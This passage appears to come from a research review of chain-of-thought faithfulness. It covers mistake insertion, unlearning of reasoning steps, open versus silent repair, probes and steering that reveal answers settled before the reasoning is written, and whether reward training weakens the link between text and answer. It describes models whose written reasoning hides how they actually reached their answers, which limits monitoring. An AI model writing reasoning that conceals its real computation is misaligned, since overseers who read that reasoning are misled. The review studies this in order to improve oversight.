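Gemma's accuracy without interference was 86.5% on GSM8K, 74.8% on MMLU and 57.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, so it followed mistakes more often on the benchmarks where it was less accurate. Llama was less accurate than Gemma on all three and followed mistakes more often on each. The same pattern appeared within MMLU, where the question format and the kinds of mistake stayed the same. Gemma followed 7.5% of mistakes in high-school psychology and 53.7% in global facts.

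Jia and Mu's comparison between question sets was flawed because the type of mistake also differed. In GSM8K they had changed numbers or operators, while in the other two sets they had inserted false statements, such as a confident claim that a wrong option was correct. To try to correct for this, they inserted false statements in GSM8K, and Gemma followed only 6.5% of them. When they changed numbers in the multistep arithmetic problems from BIG-Bench Hard, Gemma followed 64.5% of the changes. In a statistical model of all the results, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation and the type of mistake for 0.8%.

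That split understates how much the type of mistake matters. On the same multistep arithmetic problems, Gemma followed only 18.6% of the false statements, so changing a number was more than three times as effective. A wrong number matters when the rest of the calculation uses it, and averaging over all the questions hides this.

The figures for BIG-Bench Hard are probably too high as well. Two people checked a sample of the results and found that the automatic scoring had marked some right answers as wrong. In the randomly chosen part of the sample, they put the rate at 24% for BIG-Bench Hard, compared with 44% under the original labels. They found 15% for MMLU and none for GSM8K, so the order of the three benchmarks stayed the same.

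These results fit the earlier finding about model size, since in both cases the model relies on its written reasoning when it can't easily answer without it. Jia and Mu conclude that this limits monitoring, because on easy questions the monitor reads text that hardly constrains the answer, and on hard ones the model may act on a wrong step before the monitor can intervene.

Jia and Mu edited the steps that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, a small reasoning model, wrote after its long thinking section. The model's low rates therefore provide little evidence about mistakes within the thinking itself.

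### Mistakes inside a reasoning model's thinking

Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, edited the thinking section, which they call the thinking draft. A draft may try several approaches and return to the same point many times, so one wrong sum could easily have no effect on the conclusion. The researchers therefore inserted false restatements of the answer options, which any later conclusion should take into account. Some restatements moved every option to a different letter, and others corrupted the option the model had chosen.

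Xiong and colleagues inserted each restatement either as a plain continuation of the reasoning or as explicit backtracking, worded as a pause to recheck the draft. For the pen problem, the plain version might read "The options are (A) 57, (B) 37, (C) 39 and (D) 41." The backtracking version would begin "Wait, let me check the options again." The model then wrote the rest of the draft. They counted the result as faithful if the model explicitly corrected the false step and kept its conclusion, or if it followed the step and changed its conclusion to match.

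Xiong and colleagues tested six open-weight reasoning models on graduate-level science questions from GPQA and global facts questions from MMLU. Backtracking usually gave higher scores than plain continuation. When the option letters moved on GPQA, QwQ-32B scored 40% with plain continuation and 69% with backtracking, and a 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output scored 46% and 63%. They suggest that models sometimes ignore an ordinary step and continue their earlier reasoning, while a phrase that signals a check makes them reconsider. But when the false step corrupted the chosen option on MMLU, three of the six models scored higher with plain continuation.

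Scores in this study were generally higher for larger models and on easier questions. The studies score faithfulness differently, which may explain why this seems to contradict both Lanham and colleagues and Jia and Mu. If a model writes "wait, (B) is 39, not 37" and keeps its answer, Xiong and colleagues count this as faithful, whereas the original test counts it as an unchanged answer, which lowers the AOC. Strong models may correct mistakes this way more often, which would raise their scores in this study and lower their AOC in the original test.

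Xiong and colleagues also replaced the conclusion at the end of the draft and checked whether the final answer matched the new one. QwQ-32B's answer matched in only 20% of cases on GPQA and 13% on MMLU. Further reinforcement learning turned the 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output into Skywork-OR1, and lowered the match rate by 11 points on GPQA and 32 on MMLU. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning makes the final answer less dependent on the draft. But some of the replacement conclusions were bare assertions at the end of a long argument for something else. A model whose answer doesn't match one may still be relying on the rest of the draft, which it also wrote.

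### Where in the chain a mistake matters

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured confidence as well as answers. A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, before turning the scores into probabilities. Let m be the score of the best correct answer token minus the score of the best wrong one. Ye and colleagues compared this margin after the full original chain with the margin after a chain that they had corrupted at one step and cut off there:

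drop = 100 × (m_clean − m_corrupt) / |m_clean|

Both margins are also divided by a constant for each model, which cancels out of the ratio. If the margin for 39 is 4.0 after the full chain and 1.0 after "4 × 12 = 46", the drop is 75%. A negative drop means the model became more confident in the right answer.

Ye and colleagues tested three models with between 6.7 and 9 billion parameters on bracket matching, logic puzzles about invented creatures, and GSM8K. On GSM8K, corrupting and cutting the chain lowered confidence in the right answer by an average of about 96% for DeepSeek-Coder and Llama and 61% for Gemma. On the logic puzzles, where Gemma's accuracy was 99%, the same changes raised its confidence in the right answer by an average of 52%. The researchers take this as a sign that Gemma had already worked out the answer and that the chain interfered.

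They define a "reasoning horizon" as the step, other than the first, where corruption causes the largest average drop. They place it 70 to 85% of the way through the chain and report that later steps have little or even harmful influence. Their individual results vary more widely. The peak came at step 5 or 6 of 8 on GSM8K, between steps 9 and 11 of 12 on bracket matching, and between steps 11 and 16 of 16 on the logic puzzles. For two of the models on the logic puzzles, the peak was the last step, so there were no later steps to compare.

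The design also makes two changes at once, because corrupting a step meant deleting every step after it. Gemma's higher confidence on the logic puzzles could come from the shorter chain rather than the mistake. Ye and colleagues similarly acknowledge that a small drop may mean either that the model hardly uses a step or that the steps before it were already enough.

Jia and Mu's data give better support for the general idea that influence fades, though not for a horizon near the end. In their tests, models followed 33.5% of mistakes placed a quarter of the way through the reasoning, 27.4% of those at the halfway point and 22.5% of those at three quarters. Part of the decline occurs because an early mistake has more later steps to spread through. Models followed 19.7% of mistakes with one or two steps left and 41.0% of those with nine or more left.

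### Removing a step from the weights

All these tests change the text, not the model. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, object that a model can use its weights to reconstruct information removed from the text, so they remove the information from the weights.

Suppose we ask a model which spoon gets hottest in a cup of tea, and its chain of thought includes the sentence "Metal conducts heat well." Tutek and colleagues briefly train the model to make the content words of that sentence less likely, with a second term in the training objective to keep its other output close to the original. They update only one set of matrices in each layer, a part of the network that seems to store facts. Then they ask the question again without a chain of thought. If the model no longer answers "the metal one", they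 conclude that it had been relying on the information in that sentence.

This training made the removed steps between 19% and 72% less likely on average, depending on the model and the questions. It could also simply damage the model, but answers to other questions from the same set stayed the same at least 94.8% of the time, and accuracy on MMLU hardly changed.

They compared this method with their own version of the mistake-insertion test, using four small models and four sets of questions. Unlearning changed more answers in 12 of the 16 combinations. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on school science questions from OpenBookQA, unlearning at least one step changed the answer in 44% of cases, while an inserted mistake did so in 18%. For Phi-3 on StrategyQA, whose questions require several facts, unlearning changed the answer in 22% of cases and an inserted mistake in 50%. Text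 edits can therefore miss a connection between the content of the chain and the knowledge stored in the model, although neither method detects more of these connections in every case.

Tutek and colleagues call their figure a lower bound on faithfulness. An unchanged answer may mean that the unlearning failed, that the model had another way to reach the answer, or that the step played no part. A changed answer isn't conclusive either, because the model may have used the fact about metal in a way the chain doesn't describe. They also found that stronger unlearning correlated with more changed answers (0.935), and they read this as a sign that the chains were generally faithful. Some of the correlation could equally come from stronger unlearning doing more damage to related knowledge, which their checks on other questions might miss.

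### What an unchanged answer can mean

The basic test assumes that a model treats the inserted mistake like its own writing, but it may not, because the mistake comes from elsewhere and can look out of place. Jia and Mu concede that no model would spontaneously write some of their false statements, but they argue that the test is less artificial than it seems because models now often continue from text they didn't write, such as search results or another agent's work. They also found that continuations leading to a wrong answer reused more of the mistake's words, which suggests that the models used its content and weren't merely confused by it. Xiong and colleagues got similar average scores whether a model continued from its own draft or another model's, though the researchers supplied the false step in both cases.

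Redundancy is harder to deal with. The question stays in the prompt, so a model given "4 × 12 = 46" still has the 4 and the 12 in its input. A long chain may also compute the same number several times. If 48 appears in three places, changing one may have no effect, even though changing all three would make the model go wrong. Jia and Mu altered only one step at a time, and they suspect that several consistent mistakes would mislead models more often.

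James Chua described these difficulties in the comments on *Inference-Time-Compute*, an early version of his study with Evans. A commenter asked why the study used hints when the tests by Lanham and colleagues seemed much better. Chua replied that he and three colleagues had spent roughly two months trying those tests the year before and had found them awkward to run and hard to interpret.

One of his complaints is that the test forces the model to answer straight after the mistake. If the model could continue, it might write that it had made an error and would ignore it. Because it can't, and its answer stays the same, the researcher marks the chain as unfaithful. This complaint fits truncation, and the procedure of Ye and colleagues, better than it fits the original mistake-insertion test, which lets the model finish its chain. But letting the model continue doesn't fully resolve the complaint,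 because the test still counts an openly corrected mistake as no change. Researchers have to read the continuation to find the corrections, as Xiong and colleagues and Jia and Mu did with the help of language models.

Chua's other, more basic objection is that a chain can fail the test even if it accurately describes the model's computation. A model can answer "10 + 10" without writing anything, so changing its chain is unlikely to affect the answer. He would want to be able to check a model's honesty even on a question like that. Researchers could use only questions that a model needs a chain to solve, but these differ from model to model, which makes models harder to compare.

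Lanham and colleagues intend each of their tests to rule out one kind of failure, not to prove that a chain is faithful. Jia and Mu likewise claim only to measure how much the text constrains what follows. Unlearning comes closer to what Chua wants, because Tutek and colleagues use only questions that the model answers the same way with and without a chain. But they chose factual questions, partly because facts are easier to remove from a model than arithmetic, so "10 + 10" would still be a difficult case.

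## Faithfulness against accuracy after an inserted mistake

If a model's first answer was right and it keeps that answer after researchers insert a mistake into its reasoning, its accuracy score rises, but its faithfulness score on the original test by Lanham and colleagues falls. Part of the apparent trade-off between accuracy and faithfulness therefore comes from how researchers score the two rather than from how models behave.

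### Four outcomes

We consider only problems that the model first solved correctly, and only mistakes that lead to a wrong answer if the model carries them forward. After a researcher inserts "4 × 12 = 46" into the pen problem, four outcomes are possible.

| Outcome | What the model might write next | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Following (F) | "46 − 9 = 37." | 37 |
| Silent repair (S) | "48 − 9 = 39." | 39 |
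| Open repair (O) | "Wait, 4 × 12 is 48. 48 − 9 = 39." | 39 |
| Other wrong answer (X) | "46 − 5 = 41." | 41 |

If each letter stands for the share of cases with that outcome, then:

F + S + O + X = 1

accuracy = S + O

answer-change rate = F + X

Accuracy and the answer-change rate therefore always add up to 1. Suppose a new prompt, more training or steering an internal feature makes a model detect more mistakes. The numbers in this example are invented.

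| | F | S | O | X | Accuracy | Answer-change rate | F + O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 55% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 35% | 65% | 70% |
| After | 35% | 15% | 45% | 5% | 60% | 40% | 80% |

Measured by the answer-change rate, faithfulness fell by 25 points while accuracy rose by 25. But F + O, the share of cases in which the text at least accounts for the answer, rose from 70% to 80%. Fewer answers contradict the text above them, so a reader of the chain would be better off after the change.

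The 25-point fall is pure arithmetic, since any gain in accuracy on these problems lowers the answer-change rate by the same amount. F + O isn't tied to accuracy in this way. Adding the two gives

accuracy + (F + O) = 1 + O − X

so both can rise together if open repairs become more common or other wrong answers become rarer. Both would reach 100% if the model openly repaired every mistake. How often a model repairs mistakes, and whether it says so, are facts about the model that only an experiment can establish.

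### Open and silent repairs in three models

Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, collected data that fit this breakdown closely. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B on four sets of maths word problems, starting with 300 problems per set that each model had solved correctly. They inserted wrong numbers into the chains of thought and checked by hand that each one would make the answer wrong if the model carried it forward. Three students then read the continuations and classified the repairs, because the researchers couldn't get a language model to do this accurately.

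Their term "faithful recovery" covers slightly more than open repairs. It includes cases where the model comments on the mistake and cases where it redoes the calculation or states the correct value immediately afterwards without comment. The table lists all of these as visible repairs. In the remaining repairs, nothing in the text explains how the model got back to the right value. The figures are for GSM8K, with a small mistake that added 1 to a number and a large one that added 101.

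| Model | Mistake | Right answers | Visible repairs | Silent repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +1 | 79% | 51% | 28% |
| GPT-4 | +101 | 98% | 81% | 17% |
| Claude 3 Opus | +1 | 68% | 3% | 65% |
| Claude 3 Opus | +101 | 90% | 2% | 88% |
| Llama 3 70B | +1 | 32% | 3% | 29% |
| Llama 3 70B | +101 | 79% | 7% | 72% |

When the inserted mistake was small, GPT-4 changed its answer 21% of the time, Claude 32% and Llama 68%, so GPT-4 was the least faithful of the three by this measure. But GPT-4 visibly corrected most of the inserted mistakes, while Claude and Llama hardly ever did.

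Large mistakes were easier to notice, and all three models gave more right answers after them. If we count visible repairs as open, F + O also rose for GPT-4, from at most 72% with small mistakes, where 28% of cases were silent repairs, to at least 81% with large ones. After large mistakes, F + O was at most 12% for Claude and 28% for Llama, because so many cases were silent repairs. It almost certainly fell for both, unless most of their wrong answers after small mistakes were something other than what the mistake implied. The text therefore became a better guide to the answer for GPT-4, but almost certainly a worse one for Claude and Llama.

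Other changes also affected the two kinds of repair differently. When Yee and colleagues replaced ten random characters in the text before the mistake, Claude's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 70% to 99%, but its visible repairs fell from 3% to 1%. When they instead asked the model to be careful to notice and fix mistakes, its accuracy rose to 77% and its visible repairs to 16%, though most repairs remained silent.

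Yee and colleagues also found that GPT-4 recovered less often when a mistake was repeated, as Jia and Mu later suspected. On GSM8K, it gave the right answer after 79% of calculation mistakes, but after only 26% when the wrong result appeared twice. On SVAMP, a set of simpler word problems, repeating the wrong result cut visible repairs from 55% to 14% and raised repairs not shown in the text from 21% to 41%. When the text contains less evidence that a number is wrong, a model may still reach the right answer without writing out the correction.

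Yee and colleagues conclude that separate mechanisms produce the two kinds of repair. They say that whatever made one kind more common made the other rarer, but large mistakes made both more common in Llama. The results show that the two kinds respond differently to the same change, but not what happens inside the network, because the researchers only looked at the text. Planted mistakes may also differ from the ones models make themselves. Of 74 usable wrong chains that GPT-4 wrote without interference, only 7 contained a calculation mistake that it carried forward.

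### When a faithfulness score tracks accuracy

Accuracy can affect a faithfulness score even when nobody inserts a mistake. When Lanham and colleagues compared models of different sizes, they treated matching answers with and without a chain of thought as a sign of unfaithfulness. But two correct answers to the same question will match, so a model that is right 90% of the time both with and without a chain must give matching answers on at least 80% of questions, however it uses the chain.

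Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison with three families of open models. Unfaithfulness similarly rose once models became capable enough, but the turning point was not the same 13 billion parameters. It was 1 billion in the Pythia family and appeared to be below 7 billion in Llama 2.

Bentham and colleagues then noticed that some small models agreed with themselves for an uninteresting reason, which was that they preferred a particular letter. To correct for this, they shuffled the answer options and checked how often the model chose the same letter again without a chain:

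normalised unfaithfulness = (share of answers that match with and without a chain) / (share of letters that stay the same after shuffling)

Suppose a weak model nearly always chooses (A). It might match itself on 80% of questions and keep the same letter on 80% after shuffling, for a score of 1. A strong model might also match itself on 80% of questions, but after shuffling it still picks the correct option, wherever that option now appears. With four options, it keeps the same letter only about 25% of the time, so its score is 3.2.

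Accuracy explained only 2.5% of the variation in the score before this correction and 74% after it. Bentham and colleagues argue that a measure so closely tied to accuracy is too crude a test of faithfulness, and they warn against using how often a chain changes the answer.

The warning is sound, but the 74% overstates the problem with the original score. A model that reliably picks the correct answer changes letters when the options are reordered, which lowers the denominator and raises the corrected score, so the correction brings accuracy into the score. Under the original score, a model could give the same answer twice for at least two reasons, because it could answer the question correctly or because it was biased toward the letter A, and neither shows whether the chain describes the computation.

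### Accuracy on ordinary questions

Accuracy and the answer-change rate must add up to 1 only if both are measured on the same altered chains. Researchers often report accuracy on ordinary questions with no inserted mistake instead. The arithmetic then doesn't require accuracy to fall when answers depend more on the text, so any drop comes from the model or the method.

In 2023, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues tried to improve faithfulness and accuracy together by having a model split questions into simpler ones (*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*). For example, the question of whether Scooby-Doo could fit in a kangaroo's pouch splits into one question about the size of a Great Dane and another about the size of a pouch. In one version, the model answers everything in a single piece of text. In the other, called factored decomposition, it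 answers each smaller question separately, without access to the original, and then combines the results. The researchers tested an early relative of Claude 1.3 on 1,200 questions.

| Method | Accuracy | Sensitivity to inserted mistakes | Accuracy change with a misleading cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 9.6 | −11.3 |
| Decomposition in one text | 85.6% | 28.7 | −16.0 |
| Factored decomposition | 81.8% | 33.6 | −3.6 |

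Radhakrishnan and colleagues plotted accuracy against an average of their faithfulness measures. The three methods form a Pareto frontier: none of them beats another on both axes. Decomposition in one text tripled the sensitivity to mistakes and lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points. Factored decomposition lowered accuracy by another 3.8 points and increased sensitivity much less, though it also made the model far less vulnerable to misleading cues. It probably lost accuracy partly because the model can't see the original question while answering the smaller ones.

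The average also combines measures that gave conflicting results. Decomposition in one text was much more faithful than an ordinary chain when measured by sensitivity to mistakes, but a misleading cue reduced its accuracy more. The frontier describes three prompting methods on one old model, and it doesn't establish how much accuracy is generally lost for a given gain in faithfulness.

### Removing steps

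A newer test by Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, removes sentences from a chain instead of inserting mistakes. A step's removal either changes the answer or doesn't, and the share of steps that change it is called necessity. They also show the model each step alone alongside the question. The share of steps from which it recovers its original answer is called sufficiency. They combine the two into one score:

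score = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

If removing two of six steps changes the answer and one step alone is enough to recover it, the score is 0.33 × 0.83, or 0.28.

They also tested whether a prompt can make a model rely more on its steps. DeepSeek-V3.2 classified 100 film reviews as positive or negative. With the standard prompt, necessity was 11.9% and accuracy was 95%. With a prompt to break down the signs of sentiment one by one, necessity rose to 20.6% and accuracy fell to 76%.

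The prompt may have produced this apparent trade-off simply by making the model less sure of its answers. If a model only slightly favours "positive", removing almost any sentence could change its answer to "negative". Necessity would then rise without the chain becoming a better description of how the model decides. Under another prompt, the model had to explain why each step was needed. It wrote about 18 steps instead of 12, but necessity rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%.

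Comparisons between models suggest no fixed trade-off either. DeepSeek-V3.2 and a 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output both sorted news stories by topic correctly about 80% of the time, but necessity was 2.4% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 83.1% for the other model. If these figures are right, models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how much they depend on single steps.

The high figures may be unreliable, however. OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest score in the study, with 88.3% necessity and 1.6% sufficiency on film reviews. The task has only two possible answers, so random guessing would recover the original answer about half the time, and the model could still read the review. For sufficiency to be 1.6%, o4-mini must nearly always have given the opposite answer or, more plausibly, no answer that the scoring program could parse. Kimi-K2.5 scored 0% on the same task when asked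 for a single word, which is also far below chance.

Basu and Chakraborty had run into a related problem. In an early version of the news task, their program misread Claude Opus's answers and reported 27% accuracy and 73% necessity. After they fixed it, accuracy was 86% and necessity 3.5%. The scoring error had produced the same pattern of low accuracy and high step dependence that a real trade-off would.

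### Voting over several chains

Self-consistency raises accuracy in a different way, by having the model write several chains for the same question and taking the most common answer. Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, tested it with 1, 5 and 20 chains on 100 problems from GSM8K. He scored a chain as faithful if its answer differed from the one the model gave without reasoning. This resembles the measure that Bentham and colleagues criticised, and it counts a chain as faithful even when the chain turns a right answer into a wrong one.

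| Model | Accuracy, 1 chain | Accuracy, 5 chains | Faithfulness, 1 chain | Faithfulness, 5 chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78% | 90% | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 74.3% | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98% | 99% | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81% | 86% | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Mehta argues that Claude becomes more faithful and less accurate because writing several chains makes it overthink and abandon correct first impressions. The drop in accuracy was not statistically significant (p = 0.58), and the jump in faithfulness is hard to believe. He generated every chain with the same prompt and settings, whether it was the only one or one of five. Voting determines the final answer but can't change how each chain relates to the answer given without reasoning. The average faithfulness score per chain should therefore stay about the same, as it roughly did for the other three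 models. A score of 74.3% is also impossible on exactly 100 problems, which suggests that some results are missing.

The DeepSeek figures are more useful. The model was right 98% of the time with one chain, and the chain's answer differed from its answer without reasoning in 44% of cases, so at least 42% of its answers without reasoning were wrong. Accuracy was high here because the chain mattered. On problems that a model can't solve without writing out its reasoning, it can therefore be both accurate and dependent on the chain.

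### Rewarding only correct answers

Of the four outcomes, a reward for the right final answer favours S and O over F and X but doesn't distinguish between S and O. Reinforcement learning with such a reward could therefore teach a model to repair mistakes without teaching it to report the repairs. The evidence most often cited for this is a claim from *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026), repeated by Basu and Chakraborty, that the training cuts faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy stays the same.

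Han and colleagues assembled 7,186 problems in seven areas, including maths, code and law. For each one, OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer. They placed this argument at the start of the tested model's thinking and let the model continue. They then used o3 again to identify which answer the thinking, the explanation and the final answer each supported. They left out cases where the flawed argument agreed with the model's original thinking.

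The score for each problem is a product of three terms, each 0 or 1:

RF = χ(o) × χ(o′) × κ(o, o′)

Here o is the normal output and o′ is the output after the flawed argument. χ is 1 if an output is coherent, meaning that all its parts support the same answer or the text explains why they don't. κ is 1 if the reasoning or the answer differs from the normal output. About half of all outputs across 12 models failed, mostly because o′ was incoherent. The average score was 28% in maths and 70% in law. Han and colleagues suggest that a model must undo any mistake to reach the right answer to a maths problem, and that models often do this without stating the correction.

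To study the effect of training, they compared versions of two 7-billion-parameter models. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example solutions, and the reinforcement learning mainly rewards correct answers and the right format.

| Training after the base model | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.33% | 65.87% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 60.05% | 61.38% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 58.74% | – |
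| Both | 46.32% | 50.93% |

The claimed drop in faithfulness is the difference between fine-tuning alone and fine-tuning plus reinforcement learning, about 14 points for MiMo and 10 for Olmo. Reinforcement learning alone left MiMo's score almost unchanged. The result therefore applies to adding reinforcement learning to a fine-tuned model, in two small model families, and doesn't show that rewarding correct answers always lowers faithfulness. Han and colleagues say that accuracy can hold steady despite the drop, but their comparison doesn't list accuracy, only faithfulness and the share of problems they could use.

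The drop is also harder to interpret because the score counts open repairs as unfaithful. Suppose a model reads the flawed argument, writes "that's wrong, 4 × 12 is 48", and returns to 39 in both its thinking and its answer. The output is coherent, but the thinking and answer end up the same as in the normal run, so κ is 0. A model that got better at open repair would therefore score lower. Some of the 10 to 14 points could come from this rather than from silent repairs or contradictions, and we can't tell how much from the total alone.

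Han and colleagues provide separate evidence that rewards can fail to penalize incoherence. They used a published reward for reasoning steps to score outputs from four models trained on R1's output. Incoherent outputs averaged 0.67 and coherent ones 0.63. The reward came from Open-R1, a project to reproduce R1, so the result shows what one such reward would encourage, but not what shaped these models.

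Other studies give mixed evidence. Xiong and colleagues found that further reinforcement learning made one model's final answer less likely to match a replaced conclusion, which also suggests that such training weakens the link between text and answer. Basu and Chakraborty found the highest step dependence in models they describe as trained with reinforcement learning, and they argue that this training makes reasoning genuine. But much of their evidence comes from o4-mini, whose scores on film reviews are implausible. The evidence that reinforcement learning weakens the link is somewhat stronger than the evidence against it, but the size of the effect is unknown.

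### Whether a good reasoner should follow a planted mistake

Radhakrishnan and colleagues treat a changed answer as a good sign, because it suggests that the model was using the text. This matters most to someone who wants to control a model by editing its reasoning, since the edit is useless if the model returns to its previous conclusion.

Yee and colleagues argue the opposite, that a model isn't shown to be unfaithful when it points out a mistake and shows how it corrected it, because the text explains the final answer. We would not call a student's written work dishonest because the student spotted a wrong number in it. On this view, following every planted mistake shows only that a model doesn't check its work, and a test that rewards following will give such models higher scores.

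In 11 models, Basu and Chakraborty looked for a link between step dependence and a tendency to accept errors. Models with higher step-dependence scores agreed more often with a wrong answer when asked about it (a correlation of 0.53), but they also detected a planted arithmetic mistake more often (0.44). Neither correlation was statistically significant, and both use the same doubtful scores, so they don't favour either view.

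The disagreement is partly about whether the inserted text represents the model's own reasoning or a claim the model should check, such as a search result or another model's work. In the first case, following the text shows that the reasoning affects the answer, but in the second, open repair is the better response. Both responses are acceptable to someone who reads only the chain, because the text leads to the answer either way. Silent repair is a problem on both views, because the written reasoning uses 46 while the answer depends on 48.

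Even a silent repair can have an innocent explanation, since the model may have recalculated 4 × 12 from the question when it reached the subtraction. But the whole chain may also have been post-hoc, written after the model had already settled on 39. The text is the same in both cases, so to tell them apart a researcher has to find out when the model arrived at 39.

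## Answers settled before the reasoning is written

If a model has settled on 39 by the time it finishes reading the pen problem, its activations at that point should contain some trace of the answer. Researchers can use a probe to look for that trace before the model writes any reasoning. To test whether the model uses the trace, they also change the activations and see whether the answer changes.

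### Reading the answer from the last token

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five small, non-reasoning models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families on yes-or-no questions. The models had to decide whether a sentence contained an anachronism (such as an iPhone at Iwo Jima), whether a statement fitted a short logic puzzle, whether an action was socially acceptable, or whether a sentence about sport was plausible. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers recorded the activations at the colon, the last token before the chain of thought.

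They then let the model write its chain and its answer. After 500 questions, they sorted the recorded activations by the answer that followed and computed a direction:

w = (average x before a "yes") − (average x before a "no")

score = (x · w) / (|x| |w|)

The score is the cosine of the angle between a new activation x and the direction w, and a high score predicts "yes". The researchers randomised whether (A) or (B) meant "yes", so the probe could not succeed by detecting a preference for a letter.

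They tested the probe on 500 new questions and measured its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen question the model goes on to answer "yes" scores higher than a randomly chosen one it answers "no". For example, if two "yes" questions score 0.6 and 0.3 and two "no" questions score 0.4 and 0.1, three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

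| Task | AUC across the five models | Average accuracy gained from reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988 to 1.000 | +1.2 points |
| Social acceptability | 0.993 to 0.998 | −0.2 |
| Sport | 0.808 to 0.961 | +9.4 |
| Logic puzzles | 0.688 to 0.878 | +9.7 |

The AUC was above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. The probes did worst on the logic puzzles, where reasoning helped most, and Cox and colleagues infer that the models work out those answers while writing. That is plausible for the average, but the pattern reverses within the logic puzzles. The probes predicted answers best for Gemma 2 9B (AUC 0.878), which gained the most from reasoning there (24.2 points), and worst for Gemma 2 2B (0.688), which gained nothing.

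A high AUC also doesn't show that the probe has found a decision. A model that has just read about an iPhone at Iwo Jima probably represents the mismatch in some way, and a probe could detect that mismatch whether or not the model has settled on an answer. Cox and colleagues accept something close to this, as they think the direction represents a general concept such as "implausible", from which an observer can infer the answer. As support, they identified the vocabulary words that each direction promotes and found words such as "impossible" for the anachronism task. The lists for Gemma 2 2B are less convincing. The one for the sports task includes "unlikely", but also "marriage" and "schools".

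### Pushing the answer the other way

To test whether the direction w affects the answer, Cox and colleagues took questions that the model had answered correctly and steered it towards the opposite answer. They added a multiple of w to the activations at every token after the prompt, in the layer where the probe worked best. For comparison, they steered with random directions of the same length, perpendicular to w.

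The probe direction changed more answers than the random directions did for every model and task. The random directions also had a substantial effect, often changing about half of the answers at high strengths. We would expect this from a model too disrupted to reason, since guessing on a yes-or-no question gives the opposite answer half the time. The gap between the probe and random directions was clearest in the two largest models, because random directions disturbed them less. Very strong steering often left no readable answer, so the researchers had to stop many of the tests early.

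Cox and colleagues kept steering while the model wrote its final answer, so the added vector may simply have made "yes" or "no" a more likely word at that point. They acknowledge this gap. Switching the vector off just before the answer would separate this effect from a change in the reasoning, but they leave that to future work. Their results show that a direction found before the chain can control the answer, but not that a decision made before the chain controls it when the model isn't steered.

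### Invented premises and conclusions that don't follow

The steered models' chains of thought are more informative than the number of changed answers. In one example, the unsteered model rejected a sentence about Lionel Messi as implausible. Steered towards "yes", the model wrote that Messi is a basketball player, which makes the sentence plausible. In another, a puzzle stated that Mel finished above Ada in a golf tournament. The steered model repeated this, took it to mean that Ada had finished above Mel, and agreed that Ada came first. Cox and colleagues call this confabulation, meaning that the conclusion follows from the premises but at least one premise is false.

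In other cases, labeled non-entailment, the premises are true but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. In one puzzle, the steered model was told that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall and asked whether it was plausible that they were the cheapest. It wrote that limes are the cheapest and papayas cost more, then answered that the statement was implausible.

GPT-5-mini sorted the chains by these two criteria. The researchers drew 200 of its classifications at random to check how consistent it was. The sample also gives a rough estimate of how common each kind was.

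| | All premises true | At least one premise false |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion follows | 5 | 47 (confabulation) |
| Conclusion doesn't follow | 40 (non-entailment) | 108 |

When GPT-5-mini classified the same chains again, it gave the same label 81.5% of the time. The five chains in the first cell are probably mislabeled, since sound reasoning from true premises can't lead to a wrong answer.

Cox and colleagues use the confabulation cases to argue that steering doesn't merely break the model, because choosing a false premise that supports a particular conclusion takes working reasoning. They use the non-entailment cases to argue that steering doesn't act only by changing the text, because in those cases the text still supports the original answer. Both arguments are reasonable for those cases. But in more than half of the sample, the premises were false and the conclusion didn't follow from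 them, and this became more common as the steering got stronger. Some of the changed answers therefore probably came from a general breakdown of the model.

Steering is also unusual because something outside the model forces it towards a wrong answer. Cox and colleagues suggest that the same failures would occur naturally when a model starts with a confident false belief. They argue that post-hoc reasoning is often efficient, because a model that already has a reliable answer gains little from deriving it again. If the model makes a mistake partway through its reasoning, returning to its first answer may be better than continuing from the mistake. This would explain some of the silent repairs that Yee and colleagues found, but returning to the first answer would do harm when that answer is wrong.

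### Deciding whether to use a tool

Reasoning models might be different, since their training rewards them for what their reasoning achieves. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied how two of them, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, decide whether to call an available software tool or reply without one. The requests came from two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL, which both include requests that the available tools can't meet.

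A probe trained on activations from just before the first reasoning token predicted the decision with an AUC above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four cases. The probe's predictions then became less accurate, were worst about 5% of the way into the reasoning, and were almost perfect again by the end. Its prediction at the start matched its prediction at the end more than 80% of the time.

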